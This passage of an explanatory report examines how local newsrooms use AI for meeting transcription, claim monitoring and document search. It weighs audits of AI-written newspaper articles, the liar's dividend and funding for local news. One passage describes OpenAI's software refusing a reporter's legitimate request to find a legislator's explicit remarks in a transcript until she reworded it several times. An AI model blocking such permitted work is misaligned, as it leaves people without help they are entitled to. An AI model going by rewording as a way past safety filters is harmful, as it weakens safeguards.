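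CalMatters also uses language models to look for anything unusual in the records and write "tip sheets" for reporters, which it doesn't publish. In JournalismAI's *CalMatters*, CalMatters chief executive Neil Chase compares the tips to entries in a reporter's notebook: "They are notes. They are not facts." Journalists sort through the tips by hand because the software doesn't weigh news value as well as they would like, according to Chase in Newspack's *How CalMatters drove subscriber and donation growth with their new newsletter*.

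The best-known result is an analysis of more than a million votes over five years, in which CalMatters found that Democratic legislators voted "no" less than 1% of the time and often killed bills by not voting. CalMatters and CBS reported that campaigners for fentanyl laws were upset to learn that their bills had died this way. CalMatters (2024) lists about twenty stories that the database made possible in roughly its first three months.

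CalMatters compiled that list itself, and its reporters would have written some stories about the legislature anyway. AI also deserves only part of the credit, since counting votes takes a good database, not a language model. AI mainly helps by making transcription cheap enough to include every hearing.

Other newsrooms have been slower to produce stories. CalMatters had trained more than 60 outside reporters when Chase said that they were "starting to do a few stories". By April 2026, CalMatters (2026) said reporters throughout the state were using the tip sheets, and the database had expanded to Hawaii with the nonprofit newsroom Honolulu Civil Beat. The number of users or states doesn't show how many stories other newsrooms have published.

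The database could help small papers considerably. Ryan Sabalow, who uses it to report for CalMatters, spent seven years at a small newspaper in Northern California and told Editor & Publisher that back then "I cared what my two individual lawmakers were doing". A tip sheet can alert such a paper whenever either lawmaker speaks or votes. Fact-checkers rarely examine state legislators' claims, so even a simple alert would give many legislators more scrutiny than they usually get. The alerts wouldn't help a paper cover its county commission, but CalMatters plans to adapt the system for cities and counties.

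### Searching documents

Reporters also use AI to find one passage in a large set of records. At the Connecticut Mirror, a nonprofit newsroom, Angela Eichhorst had to find explicit language that a state representative had used in a 12-hour meeting months earlier. Eichhorst transcribed the video with AI and searched the text. OpenAI's software at first blocked the request because the language broke its content rules, so Eichhorst had to reword it several times. According to the newsletter News Machines, the job took three to four hours, at least eight fewer than listening to the whole recording. The newsroom checked the quotes against original documents before publishing them.

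Dana Goldstein, who covers education for the New York Times, has used Google's Gemini to search BoardDocs, where school boards post their minutes. In *Artificial intelligence & education news*, Russo quotes Goldstein's example of looking for contracts with one company among 13,000 school districts. The results needed double-checking. One reporter's experience is good evidence that a national reporter can find local records without visiting, but it doesn't show how many contracts the search missed.

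### Watching for claims

Fact-checkers need to know what politicians said and websites published today, which claims can be checked and whether they have already checked them. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has been building software for this since 2016. The software collects text from news sites, broadcasts, podcasts and social media pages and splits it into sentences, about a third of a million on a typical weekday. One model labels each sentence by the type of claim it makes, and filters cut the total to tens of thousands. Another model looks for claims that Full Fact has already checked, even if they are worded differently. Newer versions also estimate harm from how wrong a claim is, how believable it sounds and how likely people are to act on it, according to *The UK's fact-checkers are sending their AI to help Americans cover elections* (Nyariki, 2025). Fact-checkers then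 choose what to investigate.

Full Fact measured the time this saved in a trial with the Arab Fact-Checking Network. More than 25 organisations used the software, and 15 answered surveys before and after. Before the trial, only one usually spent less than an hour a day on media monitoring. Afterwards, eight could extract claims in under an hour. Seven that had never been able to check speeches live said they now could. Full Fact's *Strengthening Arab fact checking* (2026) reports that more than 145 fact-checks used the software in four months.

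These are users' estimates, collected by the software's maker, and the organisations that didn't answer may have found it less useful. The output was also modest: 145 fact-checks in four months across 15 organisations, or between two and three a month each. Some organisations might have published those checks anyway, so the software probably saved time without adding many articles. The organisations lost access in 2025 when Google stopped funding the work, and the network's leaders say staff have gone back to monitoring by hand.

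Full Fact's approach suits national politics better than the clinic rumour. The software removes predictions, since nobody can verify them yet, and "the commissioners are about to close the clinic" is a prediction. The rumour also started in a county Facebook group, which fact-checkers might not think to monitor. Full Fact had the opposite problem with a tool it built to track the British government's promises. JournalismAI's *Full Fact* describes how the software treated a county council's plan to hire 17 teachers as evidence about a national pledge, until staff fact-checkers noticed.

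In the United States, Gigafact uses AI to scan political audio for claims that its partner newsrooms might fact-check. Before the 2024 elections, this kind of work led Wisconsin Watch to respond to a podcast claim with a fact brief on whether Tony Wied, a candidate, had lobbied to raise petrol prices.

### Newspapers that publish AI's writing

Some AI tools send residents summaries of public meetings without a reporter's involvement. Civic Sunlight, a start-up that began in Camden, Maine, collects transcripts of council meetings, runs them through several language models and emails residents a summary. According to the Concord Monitor's *You can get a local news-ish product built entirely by AI* (2024), officials in nearby Belfast told its co-founder that four reporters had covered their council 25 years earlier and that now none did. Residents there may well be better off with the newsletter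 than with nothing, but no reporter is there to notice if a summary leaves out half of what happened.

Established newspapers also publish AI-written text. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) made the largest attempt to measure how much in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. They collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers put online between mid-June and mid-September 2025 and ran them through Pangram, the AI detector that NewsGuard also uses. Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing, about 9% in total.

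| | Papers with circulation under 100,000 | Papers with circulation of 100,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all articles flagged | 9.3% | 1.7% |
| Average share at each paper | 8.5% | 5.0% |
| Share at the median paper | 2.9% | 1.8% |

In the first row, small papers appear more than five times as reliant on AI as large ones. The gap narrows when each paper counts equally, and it nearly disappears at the median, where half of papers use more AI and half use less. A minority of small papers use AI heavily, while many others use little or none. The comparison includes only 24 large papers, and circulation figures, mostly from 2019, were available for only about half of the newspapers.

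Ownership and subject matter seem to explain some of the variation. More than 15% of articles at papers owned by Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media were flagged for AI use, compared with under 1% at Hearst papers. Hearst is the company behind Assembly, so a publisher can use AI heavily to find stories and rarely to write them. Advance Publications used AI in 81% of its weather articles, where turning a forecast into sentences carries little risk of harm.

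Newspapers seldom tell readers when they use AI. Russell and colleagues manually checked 200 articles flagged for AI use, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven disclosed it. They found no public AI policy at 186 of the papers, and two of the other 14 banned the use of AI.

### Where the 41% comes from

Russell and colleagues also checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human-written for false claims by hand. They found at least one false claim in 41 of the articles labelled AI-generated and in five of those labelled human-written. An article with a single wrong date counted the same as one full of invented quotes.

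The 41% of articles found to contain a false claim is a share of the 5.2% labelled as fully AI-generated, not of the 9% with some AI writing. Because the sample had only 100 articles, the true rate could plausibly be from about 32% to 51%. If the rates for AI-generated and human-written articles held for the whole collection, about 4,000 AI-generated articles and roughly 8,500 human-written ones would contain a false claim. The human-written total is higher because there are far more of those articles, but an AI-generated article was still about eight times as likely to contain a false claim.

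The paper doesn't explain how many people reviewed the articles, how they checked each claim or whether they knew which label an article had. Knowing the label could have made them look harder at the AI articles. The paper also doesn't mention matching the two groups by newspaper or subject, so some of the gap may come from newspapers that edit everything lightly. The researchers write in their limitations section that they didn't evaluate accuracy on a large scale. These problems can't easily explain away a gap of 41 to five, but I wouldn't treat eightfold as a precise figure.

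The labels are another weak point, because they come from a program, Pangram, and some of the researchers work for the company that sells it. GPTZero, a rival detector, gave the same label to 98% of a sample of articles that Pangram had labelled human and to 78% of those it had labelled AI. Pangram also flagged only five of 5,029 opinion articles that large newspapers had published before ChatGPT existed. False alarms are therefore unlikely to account for much of the 9%, but a label doesn't show how a reporter used AI. Among flagged articles with at least one long quotation, 76% had a quotation that appeared to be human-written, so many of these stories probably started with real reporting.

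### A missing check

One article in the audit, a Suncoast News report on a Board of Commissioners meeting, quoted a speaker named Koulianos as saying "We're not trying to silence anyone." Russell and colleagues couldn't find that sentence or most of the article's other quotations in the meeting transcript. Many of the missing quotations resembled things people had said, but in different words.

A careless reporter with bad notes could have made the same mistake, and a detector's label can't prove that AI did it. Either way, an editor could have compared each quotation with the recording before publication, as the researchers were able to do afterwards with the transcript. AI can make this check quick, even though it also makes plausible quotations easy to produce. Hearst trains its reporters to verify quotations with Assembly by clicking through to the moment in the recording.

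Other mistakes were even easier to catch. The Advocate-Messenger published an article about its own history that gave its print schedule as five days a week instead of two. Almost anyone on the staff could have corrected that. Consumer Reports' *AI x Journalism Summit 2026* (2026) mentions a workshop that opened with similar failures, including "reading lists citing books that do not exist". An editor could have checked those titles in a library catalogue in a few minutes.

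These errors do more damage in a newspaper than on a site like Prism's, because readers and other checkers rely on newspapers to establish what happened. Someone trying to verify a rumour about the commissioners might find the invented quotation and reasonably accept it as evidence.

### Paying residents to take notes

Newsrooms can also cover more meetings without AI. City Bureau, a nonprofit newsroom in Chicago, trains and pays residents, called Documenters, to take notes at public meetings. Its network now extends to other parts of the country. *Participatory Journalism and Its Potential in AI-Assisted Local News* describes how the notes become the basis for local news.

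Suppose a county's commission, school board, health board and planning board each meet twice a month, and a newsroom pays a resident $25 an hour for four hours per meeting, including the write-up. Covering all 96 meetings would cost $9,600 a year, less than a fifth of a local reporter's salary. An editor would still have to read the notes and follow up on the important items. Software would cost much less per meeting, so it has the advantage when a newsroom wants to follow hundreds of towns.

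A resident who takes notes can attend a meeting that nobody records, pick up the handout and ask the clerk what a vote meant. Residents also know local details, such as that the Elm Street building is the clinic. But in a small county, the note-taker may be related to a commissioner or angry with one, which isn't a problem with an audio transcript.

Paying people to attend meetings can be combined with using software to search their notes. The article on participatory journalism reports a trial of this with a chatbot trained on Documenters' notes. In Lacivita's *AI Is Increasingly Shaping Local Journalism*, City Bureau's director of product also considers how AI could support Documenters without replacing them. Newsrooms use the notes, which shows that editors find them useful. To compare residents with software properly, someone would have to send a resident to meetings that software also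 covers and count what each missed.

### Results and adoption

By the end of 2025, 53.3% of the organisations in the International Fact-Checking Network survey had integrated AI tools into their work. Another 27.7% had tested tools without adopting them, and only 5.1% used no AI, down from 20% a year earlier. Research and translation were the most common uses. The survey didn't cover whether AI had helped organisations publish more fact-checks or make fewer mistakes.

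Counts of customers have the same limit and can be inconsistent. Full Fact says on its website that more than 40 organisations in 30 countries use its software daily, while its *Annual Review 2025* gives 29 organisations in 14 countries for that year. Google's withdrawal may explain the difference. Chalkbeat, an education newsroom, has two reporters for a New York school system with more than 40 board meetings a week, and uses LocalLens to search the transcripts. American Journalism Project's *Introducing a new AI guide for local news editorial teams* (2025) says this coverage would otherwise have been impossible, which is believable, but it doesn't say how many stories resulted.

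Meeting monitors and Digital Democracy have the strongest evidence of results, because Connecticut Public, the Chronicle, MPR News and CalMatters can name stories that came from them. Full Fact's users estimate that its software saves them time. Schellmann's test is the only independent measurement among these, and it supports using AI for short summaries of meetings but not long ones. Document search has saved hours in particular cases. The audit of AI-written articles measured how often papers use AI to write them and how often the results are wrong, but not whether this gave any reporter more time to attend a meeting.

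## Does AI tip the balance against checkers at the scale of a community?

AI tools save a newsroom some hours, but they also let a company with four employees run news sites for hundreds of places. To see which effect matters more in a single county, we can compare the hours its reporters have for checking with the hours checking would take.

### A county with 15 hours a week

Suppose a county has three reporters, and each can spend five hours a week checking doubtful claims on top of their other work. The share of claims they check is

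share checked = hours available ÷ (claims per week × hours per check)

up to a maximum of 100%. All the figures for this county are illustrative. If five doubtful claims circulate each week and each takes three hours to check, the reporters need 15 hours and have 15, so they check everything. If AI makes falsehoods so cheap that forty claims circulate, they would need 120 hours, and they check only five claims, or 12.5%.

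Now suppose the reporters get AI tools, and existing records can settle half of the claims. The tools halve the time those claims take, to an hour and a half. The other half need original reporting and still take three hours, so the average check takes 2.25 hours and the share checked rises to 16.7%. If the newspaper then lays off one of the three reporters, the share falls to 11.1%, which is lower than before the tools arrived.

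| Illustrative case | Claims a week | Average hours per check | Hours available | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few claims, no AI tools | 5 | 3 | 15 | 100% |
| Many claims, no AI tools | 40 | 3 | 15 | 12.5% |
| Many claims, with tools | 40 | 2.25 | 15 | 16.7% |
| Many claims, with tools, one reporter fewer | 40 | 2.25 | 10 | 11.1% |
| Only claims with an audience, no tools | 6 | 3 | 15 | 83% |
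| Only claims with an audience, with tools | 6 | 2.25 | 15 | 100% |
| Only claims with an audience, with tools, one reporter fewer | 6 | 2.25 | 10 | 74% |

With the tools, three reporters can check about 6.7 claims a week instead of five, a third more. Once the reporters are fully busy, AI leaves this county better off only if it increases the number of claims that need checking by less than a third, and an increase from five to forty is far more than that.

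The layoff probably does more damage than the table shows, because a reporter who sat through last week's commission meeting can settle some rumours in ten minutes that would take an absent colleague longer. If losing that reporter raises the time original reporting takes from three hours to four, the share checked falls to 9.1%.

The formula also leaves out differences between claims. The three reporters could check ten claims a week, or 25%, by taking only those that records can settle. Their figures would improve, but nobody would look into the clinic rumour. Even if AI tools cut the time for these easier checks to zero, the reporters would have time for only five of the twenty claims that need original reporting, the same five they could have checked without AI by ignoring the rest.

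### Why checking might become the scarce input

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue more generally that as AI makes most work cheap to produce, growth will depend on how much of that work people can verify.

They start from the idea that the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. Local news fits this well because software can rewrite a story for less than $10.

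They then assume that the cost of checking doesn't fall in the same way. They set it equal to the checker's wage times the time the truth takes to emerge, divided by the checker's experience. The delay matters because the checker is responsible for the answer until the truth emerges. A compiler reports a programmer's mistake in milliseconds, but a rumour that commissioners will close a clinic may stay unresolved until they vote. Experience helps because a reporter who knows the commissioners can often judge sooner, but that reporter also costs more.

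Checkers gain experience by doing routine work as juniors, so Catalini and colleagues expect the supply of good checkers to shrink as AI takes over that work. For a local reporter, the routine work would be sitting through dull meetings. Newspapers were cutting reporting jobs long before software could monitor meetings, so AI is at most an additional cause of a shortage of experienced local reporters.

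An organisation will check its output only as far as checking serves its own interests, and much of the harm from a mistake falls on other people. After Prism's false story about a flood death in Gallup, city officials and the police spent time warning residents. Catalini and colleagues conclude that unverified output will grow faster than anyone's ability to check it, unless laws or insurance make producers pay for their mistakes.

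The weakest step is the assumption that checking will remain laborious. Catalini and colleagues make an exception for work that is much easier to check than to produce, such as a mathematical proof. Some local claims are similarly easy to check. For example, anyone with the official map can see which congressional district an address is in. Catalini and colleagues also warn that using AI to check AI can give false confidence if both make the same mistakes. Their paper is theoretical and mostly about companies using AI agents, so it does not estimate how fast the gap would grow in a county.

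They also expect people to spend more on whatever remains scarce, including verified facts. This may happen in medicine or finance, where a customer will pay for a guarantee. But a county weekly can't easily charge more for a fact that anyone can repeat for free, so local checking could become scarcer without becoming better paid.

Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, makes a similar argument about scientific papers. Writing a plausible paper used to take expertise and months of work, which kept many bad ones out. For the filter to keep working, Ma argues, the effort needed to check each paper, multiplied by the number of papers, must stay within the community's capacity. In the county, this condition is met when the share checked reaches 100%.

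Ma doubts that better AI will solve the problem by itself. People who only want volume can keep using unreliable systems. A better generator also lets one person produce many more papers, while a better checker still has to examine them one by one. This is less of an obstacle where software can do the whole check, but it largely applies where someone has to phone a county clerk.

### What four checks reveal about forty stories

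A local editor might try to judge a new website by checking a few of its stories. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, worked out how much such a partial check can reveal. Suppose a site has published 20 claims, exactly one is false, and the editor checks four at random. That leaves 16 claims unchecked, so the chance of missing the false one is 16 in 20, or 80%. If the site has published 40 claims and one is false, four random checks miss it 90% of the time.

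Bańka and Chudziak use Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability after new evidence, to calculate the chance that a site is reliable given that it passed. Suppose the editor initially thinks the site is equally likely to have no false claims or exactly one. If four checks find no false claims, the chance that the site is reliable rises from 50% to 56% for a site with 20 claims, and to only 53% for a site with 40.

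So a publisher can make a false claim harder to find by surrounding it with true ones. Bańka and Chudziak tested this on sets of claims that other researchers had already labelled true or false. When a checker examined five claims, the chance that an unreliable set with two false claims would pass rose from 22% for a set of ten to 88% for a set of eighty. A checker would have to examine five claims out of ten, or 40 out of 80, for a pass to make the set at least 80% likely to be reliable. Someone who wants residents to believe one false story can supply the true claims cheaply by publishing accurate rewrites of other papers' reporting.

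These calculations assume that the checker chooses what to check at random and never makes a mistake. A good local editor might instead start with the quotation from a school principal nobody has heard of. That could work much better than four random checks, but it depends on the editor knowing the community.

Checks also add up over time. Suppose a site publishes forty stories a week, one of them false, and an editor checks four of the forty at random. The chance that the editor has missed every false story is about 35% after ten weeks and 0.4% after a year. A source can therefore earn or lose a reputation even though each week's checks reveal little, as long as it keeps the same name and someone keeps checking.

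### How many falsehoods need an answer?

Forty claims a week are much less of a problem if hardly anyone sees them. *Echoes of Doubt*, a study of whether teaching people about generative AI helps them recognise false news, cites earlier research which found that internet users came across misinformation less often than commonly assumed. Most AI-written local sites also seem to have very few readers. Suppose only six of the county's forty claims gain an audience. The three reporters have 15 hours for checking. With the tools, they need 13.5 hours to check all six. Without the tools, they would need 18 hours and could check only five.

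The margin is small, however. If eight claims gained an audience, the reporters would check 83% of them. If six did but all needed original reporting, the tools would save no time and the reporters would again check five.

Claims are also unlikely to arrive evenly, and reporters can't save spare hours from a quiet week for a later flood. If 15 false or doubtful claims gained an audience in the week of a flood, the three reporters could check 44% of them, and a wrong answer about a road or a shelter might be dangerous.

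Checkers can choose which claims to check, and Catalini and colleagues expect all large-scale checking to come down to sampling and setting priorities. It usually makes sense to pick the claims that are spreading fastest or could do the most harm. But choosing takes time. If reporters spend five minutes on each of the forty claims, that takes more than three hours and leaves time for five checks instead of six. Monitoring software could reduce that time, and residents can send in rumours for free, though neither will find everything in a private Facebook group.

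Checkers who wait to see which claims become popular also end up answering them after many people have read them. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reported on research in which fact-checks didn't undo all the damage that fabricated videos did to politicians. The share of claims checked therefore overstates how much harm checkers prevent.

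With these numbers, AI tips the balance against the county's checkers if more than six or seven falsehoods a week gain an audience, or if somewhat fewer do and most of them need original reporting. Nobody has counted how many falsehoods gain an audience in a real county, or how many of those need original reporting. Gallup is only one case, but its trouble in July 2026 came mainly from two widely shared false stories. Three reporters with 15 hours could probably have dealt with those, so the loss of the daily newspaper seems to have mattered more there than the number of falsehoods.

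### Trusting the source instead

Most people judge a story by who published it instead of checking each claim, and they believe it if that source has usually been right. If residents believe the county weekly and ignore sites they have never heard of, checkers don't need to answer most of the forty claims.

Generative AI might even strengthen this habit. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) tested this in an early 2025 experiment with the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a large German newspaper. They randomly assigned 17,199 readers to one of two quizzes. Readers asked to tell AI-generated pictures from real ones got 28% of the answers right, while those asked to name the countries where real pictures were taken got 88% right.

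The AI quiz made readers more worried about misinformation and slightly less trusting of every news source, including the Süddeutsche Zeitung. Trust fell by about 0.05 standard deviations, which is a small change. Campante and colleagues estimated a fall of 0.1 in an earlier version of the study. Yet over the next three days, these readers visited the newspaper's site 2.5% more often than the other group. After five months, the share who still subscribed was 1.1 percentage points higher, meaning about a third fewer had cancelled.

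Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which AI makes every source less reliable, but trustworthy sources can limit the damage. People trust their newspaper less, but they trust the alternatives even less, so the newspaper becomes relatively more valuable.

The result is encouraging for a paper that people already read, but 94% of the participants were already subscribers. Heavy readers accounted for the extra visits, while light readers, who came to the site about once every three days, didn't change their behaviour. Residents of a county whose paper has closed have no subscription to keep, and the same worry about fakes might send them to a good paper in the next county or just make them doubt everything.

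When a newspaper closes, its reputation, which took decades to build, also disappears, and a new outlet, however honest, starts without one. Companies that buy established sites, such as Brown Brothers Media, can use the old reputation to make AI-written articles seem credible when residents have no reason to trust them. Impostors with local-sounding names, such as the South Florida Standard, gain a little trust because real papers have similar names.

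A model by Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025), in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, makes this problem more precise. Some readers can tell true stories from false ones and visit only for the true ones. Others can't, and visit for both. Publishers earn money from visits, and false stories cost less to produce. If both groups value news equally, every publisher sticks to the truth only when

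share of readers who can tell + cost of a false story relative to a true one > 1

If inventing a story costs half as much as reporting one, more than half of readers must be able to tell the difference. If it costs 5% as much, more than 95% of readers must be able to. AI lowers the relative cost of a false story, and impostor sites lower the share of readers who can tell it from a real one.

Below that threshold, false and true stories generally coexist, so the result doesn't mean that honest papers disappear. The model also leaves out reputation, so publishers in it lose nothing next year by lying today. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet acknowledge that adding reputation might be an important extension. It gives an established newspaper a strong reason to be honest, but gives little reason to an operator who can buy a new domain name for $10.

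### What a signature can prove

Provenance records can make sources easier to recognise. A camera, phone or publisher attaches a cryptographic signature to a file, and software can confirm where the file came from and whether anyone has altered it since. Catalini and colleagues expect these records to make some checking cheap enough to be worthwhile, and they expect buyers to pay more for material that has them.

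A digital signature would help with some of the fakes that local reporters have encountered. Someone could copy a newspaper's name and design but not its signature, and a station could show that a flood photograph came from its own camera. This works only if readers or platforms look for signatures and know which publisher is the real one, because an impostor can sign its own articles too.

A signature also can't show that the contents are true. A signed story may contain an invented quotation, and a signed video may show a staged event. A resident who doubts that commissioners voted to close the clinic can learn from the signature who published the story, but not whether the publisher was at the meeting.

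Signatures may also make unsigned material harder to believe, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out. Suppose that of every 100 recordings of local officials in circulation, 90 are genuine and ten are fake. If none are signed, a listener who knows this should think a recording 90% likely to be genuine. If phones and cameras sign 80% of the genuine recordings, and fakers can't forge signatures, 28 recordings are left unsigned. Only 18 of those are genuine, so an unsigned recording is 64% likely to be genuine. A resident's genuine recording of a commissioner, made on an old phone that doesn't sign recordings, would then be easier to dismiss than before.

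### Calling real evidence fake

Legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit someone gets from dismissing real evidence as fake. The more people know that AI can fabricate a recording, the more plausible the excuse becomes. Local officials used this excuse before current AI tools existed. Jim Fouts, the mayor of Warren, Michigan, dismissed recordings of offensive remarks about women and Black people as "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were authentic.

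*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports the largest test, five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants read or watched a real news story about one of four former politicians making an insensitive or embarrassing remark. Some then saw no response from the politician. Others saw a response, written by the researchers, that claimed the story was false. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents.

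Among people who had read about the scandal, the false claims raised support for the politician by an average of 0.17 to 0.21 standard deviations compared with silence. In the first experiment, the share who opposed the politician fell from 44% to 32–34%. Even supporters of the other party became less hostile.

The excuse mostly failed when people had watched a video, with no significant gain in three of the four comparisons. Blaming opponents did produce a significant gain in an experiment just after the 2022 elections. Schiff and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that more people had heard of deepfakes by then.

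The excuse may not depend much on AI. In another of the experiments, claiming misinformation did better than apologising but not significantly better than a plain denial, so lying about a scandal may work with or without any mention of fakes.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, got a different result for video. They showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, genuine clips of two American state legislators slurring their speech, and asked them to imagine finding the clips online with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 when they called the video a deepfake, and 2.97 and 3.01 when they apologised.

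The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Schiff and colleagues compared claiming a video is fake with staying silent, while Grohmann and colleagues compared it with apologizing. An apology confirms the accusation, so part of the gap may come from the apology lowering the leadership scores. Consistent with this, Grohmann and colleagues found that people who read the deepfake claim were more likely to think the video was fake, but this accounted for only about a sixth of the total difference in scores. Their experiment ran in early 2024, and realistic AI video has become much easier to make since then, so the excuse may work better now than either study found.

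Outside the laboratory, the excuse can fail badly. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, studied the reaction when Mubarak Ardol, a Sudanese politician, claimed in 2023 that a genuine leaked recording of a private conversation was made with AI. Of 105 of the most popular comments on his statement, 91.4% expressed distrust of it and only 1.9% accepted it. Many commenters argued that AI couldn't have produced the overlapping voices, local slang and private jokes, while others already disliked Ardol. The most popular comments aren't a sample of the Sudanese public, and AI's limits have changed since 2023. But people in a small town may also recognise a commissioner's turns of phrase when outsiders couldn't.

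Looking closely at a video is a poor way to settle such a dispute. In *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security Phase II* (2026), 58.7% of participants were convinced that synthetic videos were real. People who said they were extremely familiar with deepfakes identified them no better than people who said they weren't familiar at all.

Detection software misses some fakes and flags some genuine videos. *Latent Advection Deficit* (2026) describes a detector that caught 90% of AI-generated videos but also flagged 26% of authentic clips in one test. Suppose one in ten disputed local videos is fake. Out of 100 videos, the detector would correctly flag nine fakes and wrongly flag about 23 genuine ones, so most of the videos it flagged would be genuine. The detector also worked badly on footage with little movement, such as most council meetings. Other detectors may do better, but a commissioner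 who wants to deny a real video could cite any detector that wrongly flags it.

A denial can also help the person who makes it without convincing anyone. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) argues that at the International Criminal Court, a claim that a video is AI-generated can help a defendant even if the judges eventually reject it, because someone first has to deal with it. In Pikesville, police took about three months to announce that the recording of the principal was fake. Establishing that a recording is genuine can take just as much work.

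There is some evidence that fact-checking is worthwhile. In one of Schiff and colleagues' experiments, a fact-check rejecting the politician's excuse erased the small gain in support. But the county's three reporters have limited time for this work. If a commissioner calls a genuine recording a deepfake, and tracing the original file and interviewing everyone who was in the room takes ten hours, they have five hours left for checking that week, enough for two more checks.

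## Which kinds of funding have kept local reporting alive?

Advertisers and subscribers increasingly don't pay for local reporters. Foundations, governments and technology companies have all put money into local news, and most of them can name a good story it paid for. That is weak evidence that the funding made a difference, because the newsroom might have published the story anyway.

Better evidence that funding works would be that an outlet is still publishing after the grant ends, that it publishes more verified local reporting than it would have without the money, or that residents or officials act differently because of its reporting. An outlet can achieve one of these without the others. A newspaper can survive on a subsidy for years without sending a reporter to the county commission, and a newsroom can expose a sheriff's misconduct and still close within a year.

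### Foundations

The largest philanthropic effort in the United States is Press Forward, a coalition of foundations that set out in September 2023 to give at least $500 million over five years. *Two Years of Catalytic Support for Local News* (Impact Architects, 2025), which Press Forward commissioned, counted at least $405 million in grants by the end of June 2025.

Only $146.9 million of that, or 36%, went directly to news outlets, including $76.2 million to local or neighbourhood ones. Organisations that support journalism received $230.3 million, about half of which went to intermediaries that pass money on or pay for staff. These include the American Journalism Project, which makes grants to nonprofit newsrooms and coaches their managers, and Report for America, which places journalists in newsrooms. If every dollar given to the intermediaries reached a newsroom, the newsrooms' share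 would rise to two-thirds.

Most of Press Forward's money for outlets went to nonprofits. Companies that own chains of newspapers received $0.8 million, so the money is mainly for building new institutions, not for saving the weeklies that are closing. Some states also received far more than others. Pennsylvania received $26.3 million, about $2 per resident, while Iowa, which lost more newspapers than any state except Illinois in the latest Medill count, received $300,000, about nine cents per resident. Journalism grants more broadly are also unevenly spread. Poynter reported Medill's finding that 98% of the money in the 10,000 largest grants of the previous five years went to organisations in urban areas.

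Press Forward made one large round of grants to small outlets, giving $20 million to 205 newsrooms, or just under $100,000 each. The evidence that the grants changed behaviour comes from the funder's own *Impact Report* (2026), which describes how Santa Cruz Local, a California news site, found that a city policy gave federal immigration agents access to licence plate data in violation of state law. The contract was cancelled after a public outcry. The reporting clearly changed what officials did, but the case doesn't show that the site would have missed the story without the grant.

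A Press Forward grant probably doesn't explain the Ouray County Plaindealer's reporting on the local sheriff's office, because the paper did that work before the money arrived. The Plaindealer is run by a married couple in a Colorado county of about 5,000 people. As Press Forward was handing out the money, CJR reported that the paper had recently covered the sheriff's office and that 93% of voters had then chosen to recall the sheriff. The case is better evidence that Press Forward chose well than that its grants produced more reporting.

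It is too early to tell whether these newsrooms will survive, since Press Forward is paying for coaching through 2026 and many haven't yet had to manage alone. Press Forward had LION Publishers, an association of independent news sites, audit each newsroom's finances and staffing instead of asking for written reports. Repeating those audits after the grants end would be a good test of whether the newsrooms can last. According to the Medill Local News Initiative, LION found that members with staff who work on raising revenue had median revenue 700% higher than members without. Richer outlets can more easily afford such staff, though, so hiring them may not cause much of that gap.

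Foundation money reduces dependence less than a list of grants suggests. Press Forward's members also finance the intermediaries, so a newsroom with grants from both the coalition and an intermediary may be relying on the same few foundations twice. The MacArthur Foundation, one of the coalition's leading members, describes its local news programme as a "time-limited investment through 2028", the year Press Forward's five years also end. Would-be recipients already watch these foundations closely. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *After Shaky Start, Philanthropy Coalition's $500 Million Local News Effort Takes Shape* quotes Stefanie Murray, who runs a journalism centre in New Jersey, as saying "Everyone reads the tea leaves." She had drafted a detailed application for a grant that nobody had offered yet.

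Some philanthropists buy newspapers instead of making grants. The National Trust for Local News, a nonprofit that owns community papers, announced in May 2025 that it was selling 21 of its Colorado papers to a for-profit company in Arizona. The papers may continue under the new owner, but readers who thought a charity had secured their paper's future now depend on that company's plans.

### Students in southern Illinois

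Most philanthropy misses places like the five counties that lost their papers when Paddock Publications closed its downstate weeklies. In late summer 2026 the Illinois Press Foundation received $100,000 to start Southern Illinois Source with the journalism school at Southern Illinois University. Southern Illinois Source began publishing in October and plans to use students and freelancers to cover the region and to share their stories with outlets across the state.

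$100,000 pays for just under two reporters for one year at $53,000 each, not counting the cost of editing. Students cost less, and a rise in newsprint prices is unlikely to close a university. But students graduate, and they leave for the summer while county boards keep meeting. The university's earlier reporting lab, which concentrated on Alexander County, was also short of money. Its founders wrote in a funding proposal, Southern Illinois University's *The Saluki Reporting Lab*, that donors had paid to start it but that it had no money for equipment, teachers' pay or long-term planning.

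Southern Illinois Source is an affiliate of Capitol News Illinois, a statehouse news service that grew on large grants from one funder, the McCormick Foundation. The foundation gave the service $700,000 in its first four years, then committed $2 million over three years. Southern Illinois Source is only weeks old, so it is too early to know whether it will survive or what it will change. The best early sign of success would be a student attending every meeting of all five county boards next July.

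### New Jersey's consortium

New Jersey has given grants for local news for longer than any other state. In 2018 its legislature created the Civic Information Consortium, a nonprofit that gives state money to newsrooms, training programmes and community projects. The consortium has awarded about $13.8 million since 2021.

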